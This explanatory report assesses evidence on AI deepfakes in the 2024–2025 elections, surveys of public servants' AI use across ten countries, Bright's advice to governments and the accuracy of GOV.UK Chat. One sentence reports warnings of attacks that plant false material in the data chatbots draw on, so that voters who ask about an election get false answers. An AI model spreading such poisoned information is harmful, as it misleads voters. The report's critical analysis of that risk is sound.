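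In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, prepared for a parliamentary committee in January 2025, Stockwell gave two main reasons. First, AI-generated falsehoods were few compared with other kinds, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. Second, the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the deepfakes reinforced existing loyalties and did little to sway undecided voters.

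Misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued that the alarm about AI and elections was greater than the evidence justified. Evidence from 2024 supports their view on election results. A separate Swiss study, described in EPFL's *Can AI influence election outcomes?*, also found that AI had only a marginal effect on that year's elections.

The evidence gives weaker support to the claim that AI did no harm. A count of viral cases cannot detect a small effect in a close local race, and AI can harm an election without changing its result. Stockwell describes voters who were unsure whether election material was real, and a candidate who received abuse after people wrongly claimed he was AI-generated. Other people made pornographic deepfakes of women in politics, and some of these women said they felt sick and distressed. Stockwell fears that such attacks will discourage women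 from standing for election.

The evidence that deepfakes harmed the politicians personally is much stronger than the evidence that they reduced trust in general. The Turing survey was run only once, so it cannot show a decline in trust. In the humanness experiments, participants suspected that human writing was AI-generated, but they had been told to expect AI.

The threat has also changed since the British vote. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the Turing centre's finding of "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the American presidential campaign. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) reports that people misused AI in the 2025 elections for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. He also warns of attacks that plant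 false material in the data chatbots rely on, so that voters who ask about an election get a false answer.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write that by 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters. This form of AI persuasion has the strongest experimental results, and counting viral posts would miss it because the conversations are private.

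## Public servants' use of AI in ten countries and Bright's advice to governments, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Bright and four colleagues extended their 2023 survey of British public servants to other countries. They questioned 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain). Esnaashari and colleagues published the results in November 2026. Overall, 68% had used generative AI at work and 74% had used AI of some kind.

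| | UK | US | EU | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 999 | 950 | 568 | 845 |
| Aged under 30 | 12% | 19% | 41% | 52% |
| Had used generative AI at work | 55% | 70% | 65% | 84% |
| Had used any AI at work | 61% | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Said their organisation had adopted AI | 36% | 32% | 19% | just over 50% |

Public servants used generative AI mostly for office work. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to edit documents or write reports. Working directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. ChatGPT was still the most popular tool, but Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini now also had many users. Use was highest in technology jobs (88%) and education (79%), and lowest in social welfare and housing (49%).

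### How far to trust the figures

Esnaashari and colleagues say generative AI use in the UK rose from 22% in 2023 to 55% in 2025. Use clearly grew, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2023 figure counts current users in five public services, while the 2025 figure covers the whole public sector and appears to include people who had tried generative AI and stopped. Across the ten countries, about one in seven people who had ever used AI no longer did. If the same was true of generative AI in the UK, around 47% were still using it.

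The comparison is somewhat fairer in education. In 2023, 30.5% of school staff and 36% of university staff used generative AI. In 2025, 70% of UK education workers had used some kind of AI, and nearly all AI users in education use generative AI. Use in education therefore roughly doubled, even allowing for some who had stopped using it.

The 68% for all ten countries is the share of all respondents, not weighted for the size or make-up of each workforce. South Africans were a quarter of the sample, and without them the figure falls to about 63%. South Africa's lead is partly a result of who took part, because its respondents were younger than the others and more of them were supervisors or worked in technology, all of which go with higher use. Pooling the countries may also hide a difference between the sexes. Men were only slightly more likely than women to have used generative AI (70% against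 67%), whereas in the 2023 British survey they were about 50% more likely. But 73% of the South African respondents were women, which raises the women's average.

The EU sample has only 59 to 91 people in each country, too few for national comparisons. The questionnaire was in English everywhere, so Polish and Spanish respondents had to be comfortable reading English as well as belong to Prolific. They may not be typical of their country's public servants.

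Esnaashari and colleagues give facial recognition as an example of perceptive AI, but the definition they list for respondents describes healthcare systems that predict missed appointments or staffing levels. Those systems make forecasts and do not interpret images or sound. If respondents read that wording, the 67% of South African respondents who reported using perceptive AI were answering a question about forecasting systems.

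Polls that do not rely on Prolific give lower figures. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reports that 43% of American public sector employees polled by Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 used AI at least a few times a year. The ten-country survey found 74%, even though Gallup asked several months later and counted very occasional use. In Britain, YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* puts current use at 41% among education workers, in both the public and private sectors. The Turing team's figures are probably too high for the whole workforce.

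The data were also 20 months old when the paper appeared. Euronews (2026) reported in February that a newer survey of 3,335 public servants, also in ten countries, found that 74% used AI but only 18% thought their government used it very effectively. The match with the earlier 74% is partly a coincidence, because five of the ten countries were different. Google sponsored the newer survey, and the research firm Public First ran it online with about 300 people per country, so it is no more reliable than the earlier one. Gallup's 43% is the better estimate for the United States.

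### Workers ahead of their employers

In every region, more people had used AI than said their organisation had adopted it, which Esnaashari and colleagues take as evidence of bottom-up adoption. The gap is widest in the EU, where 65% had used generative AI and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Even if everyone in that 19% had used generative AI, another 46% of EU respondents had used it without knowing of any AI adoption by their organisation. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 19% in the UK. The evidence for bottom-up adoption is therefore much stronger in the EU sample than in the UK, where Bright's team first described it.

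"As far as they knew" matters because a teacher, for example, may not know what software the local authority has bought. The survey also had no question about who supplied the tool each person used.

YouGov found that 71% of British workers who used AI said they used tools that their employer neither required nor prohibited, and 11% said they used tools that their employer discouraged or banned. YouGov calls this pattern "bottom up". But the most common tool was Copilot (58%), ahead of ChatGPT (48%), and employers often supply Copilot with Microsoft's office software. Many of these workers may therefore have been using a tool that their employer had paid for but did not require. That carries less risk to privacy than a nurse pasting notes into a free chatbot.

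Managers also seem to matter once an organisation has adopted AI. Gallup found that in American public-sector organisations that had done so, 65% of employees with strong support from their managers used AI frequently, compared with 37% of those with weak support. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest passing guidance through supervisors, who were more likely than their staff to have used generative AI (77% against 62%) and knew more about the rules.

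### Time saved and higher expectations

About 80% of users said generative AI had made them more productive, but people can misjudge their own productivity. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, cites a study in which users believed AI had raised their productivity when it had lowered it. It also cites the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot, which found no evidence of improved productivity.

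In the autumn 2025 Civil Service People Survey, which had 343,961 respondents, 27% said AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). This is more specific than a general impression, though still self-reported. The respondents make up a very large share of the civil service, and the results do not depend on who joins a survey website.

The differences between departments fit poorly with the idea that AI's best use is routine processing. The share of staff who noticed savings of an hour or more was 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but only 22% at HM Revenue and Customs and the Department for Work and Pensions, which handle huge numbers of tax and benefit transactions. Staff there may have had less access to the tools, or ordinary software may already do much of their routine work.

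Esnaashari and colleagues also asked whether generative AI had increased what was expected of people at work, and 29% of users said it had. They cite "only 29%" in the abstract as a reason to question how transformative AI has been, but in the discussion they call the same figure "nearly a third" and warn that employers may absorb the time saved by demanding more. That would undermine the case for a four-day week, which Bright's team had suggested after the 2023 survey.

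The warning applies mainly to South Africa. More than half of users there reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. South Africans made up about three in ten AI users but more than half of those who said expectations had risen. Across the sample, 67% of users said generative AI freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work, so employers had not claimed all the time saved. The survey had no question about changes in working hours.

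### Guidance that few people know

Only 8% of UK respondents said they had heard of the Generative AI Framework for HM Government, which the government published in January 2024. About 9% of American respondents and nearly 30% of South African respondents also claimed to know this British document, which suggests that some people tick any official-sounding title. True awareness in the UK may therefore be below 8%.

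However, the framework was written for central government, where only 21% of the UK respondents worked. A primary school teacher who has never heard of it may still have good guidance from the school. In February 2025, a month before the survey, the government also published a broader AI Playbook, which the survey did not cover.

More worryingly, 65% of UK respondents said there was not enough guidance. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) describes a survey of 287 UK public servants in finance, transformation and digital roles. Just under a third said their organisation provided enough guidance on generative AI, and 42% had encountered errors that the AI caused in their work.

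### What Bright advised

Bright had asked the government to deal with this problem in August 2024, a month after Labour took office. *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright, 2024), published in *The Political Quarterly*, recommended rolling out the same framework across the public sector, with particular attention to local government. Bright's co-authors, Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, co-directed the Turing's public policy programme. The article focuses on a possible conflict between productivity and equity. AI could save time, but the benefits might go mostly to people who are already well off and well connected. During the pandemic, over a million children and their families had no adequate device or connection at home, and a better government chatbot would not help them.

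Margetts and colleagues argue for what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls a "pro-human" direction for AI, in which it takes over tasks that staff find tedious so that they can provide a better service. They say AI should not replace staff or make whole decisions, and that public services are in no state for job cuts. They also hope that AI can improve budgets by showing how spending in one area, such as schools, affects another, such as health. They cite research on Colombia in which optimising 10% of public spending could improve the government's performance against its targets by up to 50%, though governments would still have to decide what their targets should be.

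Their recommendations are mostly about expertise. They argue that over 50 years, long contracts with computer services companies had stripped government of people who understood its systems. They wanted a strong digital centre in government, a senior digital appointment in every large department, a unit responsible for citizens' access to the internet, and research by independent partners. The government had already announced the digital centre. Pearson later interviewed Margetts for *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*. Margetts thought ministers had built a strong centre but still talked more about productivity gains than about the investment needed to get them.

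The three authors discussed the article in February 2025 in *AI and Public Services*, an episode of University College London's podcast UCL Uncovering Politics. The episode notes list Bright as head of "AI Safety", but his Turing team worked on online safety. In his interviews with Ipsos and *eolas Magazine*, he discusses errors, bias and public trust, not catastrophic risks from AI.

Bright told the polling company Ipsos that AI "should focus on automating really easy tasks", leaving people the work that needs human intelligence. Patel and Cameron, in *The future of AI in public services*, also quote him as wanting systematic procedures for checking whether an algorithm was still working as well as its users thought, because having a person involved is not enough. He also argued for caution on political grounds, because a technology has little chance once the public has decided against it.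 In a later interview he gave genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples.

That interview, eolas Magazine's *Harnessing AI for better public service delivery*, contains his most direct advice on public-facing systems. The magazine quotes him as saying that nearly a third of school respondents used generative AI daily, but in his 2023 survey that was the share who used it at all. He also says that over 80% of about 140 million decision-based transactions show high potential for automation "using existing AI capabilities", but the transaction study did not test whether existing AI could automate them.

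### When the chatbot is wrong

Bright sees a large role for chatbots in public services. In Public First's *The Future of Public Services*, he imagines them guiding people through applications and even filling in the forms, so that fewer applications fail on technicalities. But he told *eolas Magazine* that getting a chatbot to give the right answer every time is "incredibly difficult". He therefore advises governments to assume that chatbots will sometimes fail and to prepare ways to put things right. He says governments should also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and make sure that services work for everyone. He calls a system that marginalises vulnerable groups "dangerous".

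The British government has since provided a test of this advice. In May 2026 it added GOV.UK Chat, which uses official guidance to answer questions, to its GOV.UK app (Horton, 2026, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*). According to Chichet, in *AI in UK Public Services*, the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in early benchmarks to 90% in later tests, and more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in public pilots. At 90% accuracy, about 2,600 of the answers to those questions would be inaccurate.

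Many of those would be incomplete rather than simply false. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), a government blog post, reports that the chatbot often answers some parts of a question but not others. The chatbot warns users that it can make mistakes and links to official pages where they can check its answers. The government also reports that it is more accurate on these questions than the widely used consumer assistants many people would otherwise ask.

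GOV.UK Chat does not decide who is entitled to anything, which limits the damage from its errors. But as Chichet points out, information affects whether people apply. Someone who qualifies for a benefit but reads in a chatbot's answer that they do not may never apply, which leaves no official decision to appeal. That makes the redress Bright calls for harder to provide than when an application is wrongly rejected. The links help confident readers most, and the vulnerable users he worries about are probably the least likely to follow them and spot the error.

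### Objections to rapid adoption

Mackenzie-Gray Scott objects mainly to making the public responsible for catching such mistakes. He argues that telling people they have dealt with AI does little for them if they must then work out what went wrong and pursue a complaint. He accepts notices and complaints procedures as part of the answer but wants the state to take most of the responsibility. Public bodies would assess a system's effect on human rights before using it, and approval for high-risk systems would expire unless renewed. He also wants regular audits, compulsory reporting of failures and an independent regulator.

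Bright would probably agree with some of this, since he also wants continuous checks on algorithms. But he leaves more to the good practice of public bodies. His advice is mainly about how to introduce AI well, whereas Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants legal powers to stop its use.

They also differ on which work is suitable for AI. Bright starts with easy, repetitive tasks, and the transaction study likewise looked for routine ones. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also considers whether a mistake could interfere with someone's rights.

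| | A mistake could interfere with rights | A mistake probably would not, or could be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Unsuitable | Possibly suitable, for instance to test a system |
| Routine tasks | Feasible, but may be unsuitable | Suitable |

The second test improves on sorting tasks only by how routine they are. Checking a benefit claim may be as routine as renewing a fishing licence, but an error can leave a family without money. Mackenzie-Gray Scott adds that reliable systems make their human supervisors less attentive, so the rare mistake is more likely to get through. Bright's 2025 study of working time considered the consequences of errors, so the disagreement is smaller than his remarks about easy tasks suggest.

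Other parts of Mackenzie-Gray Scott's case are weaker. He assumes that AI struggles with varied work, which was truer of earlier systems than of current generative AI. He also suggests discussing a ban on any public sector system whose engineers cannot explain why it made an error. Taken literally, this could rule out the language models that public servants already use to draft emails, a task in which mistakes usually do little harm.

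A report from the universities of Southampton and Cambridge is much closer to Bright's position. The Bennett Institute's *AI could improve UK public services* (2025) summarises the report's warning that, without regulation, public oversight and investment in skills, AI could cause job losses, increase inequality and hand control to unaccountable technology companies. Wendy Hall, a co-author of the report, nevertheless calls AI "too profound a breakthrough not to use". The report draws on workshops with leaders in healthcare, law, policy and research, so it offers informed judgement but no new measurements of these harms.

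The Southampton and Cambridge authors share Bright's concern about inequality but put more weight on the market. They want government to consider alternatives to the few companies that dominate AI, while Margetts and colleagues concentrate on giving government enough expertise to deal with those companies. The Southampton and Cambridge authors are also more hopeful about some high-stakes uses. They think AI, with safeguards, could reduce errors and delays in judicial decisions, whereas Bright would start with much easier tasks.

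The disagreement about jobs is partly about timing. Margetts told Pearson that AI can certainly lead to job losses, but that these usually come slowly and that parts of jobs are more likely to disappear than whole ones. In March 2025, only 16% of public servants who used AI and 23% of those who didn't were concerned about job security. Their answers cannot show what employers will do once the tools can handle more of the work.
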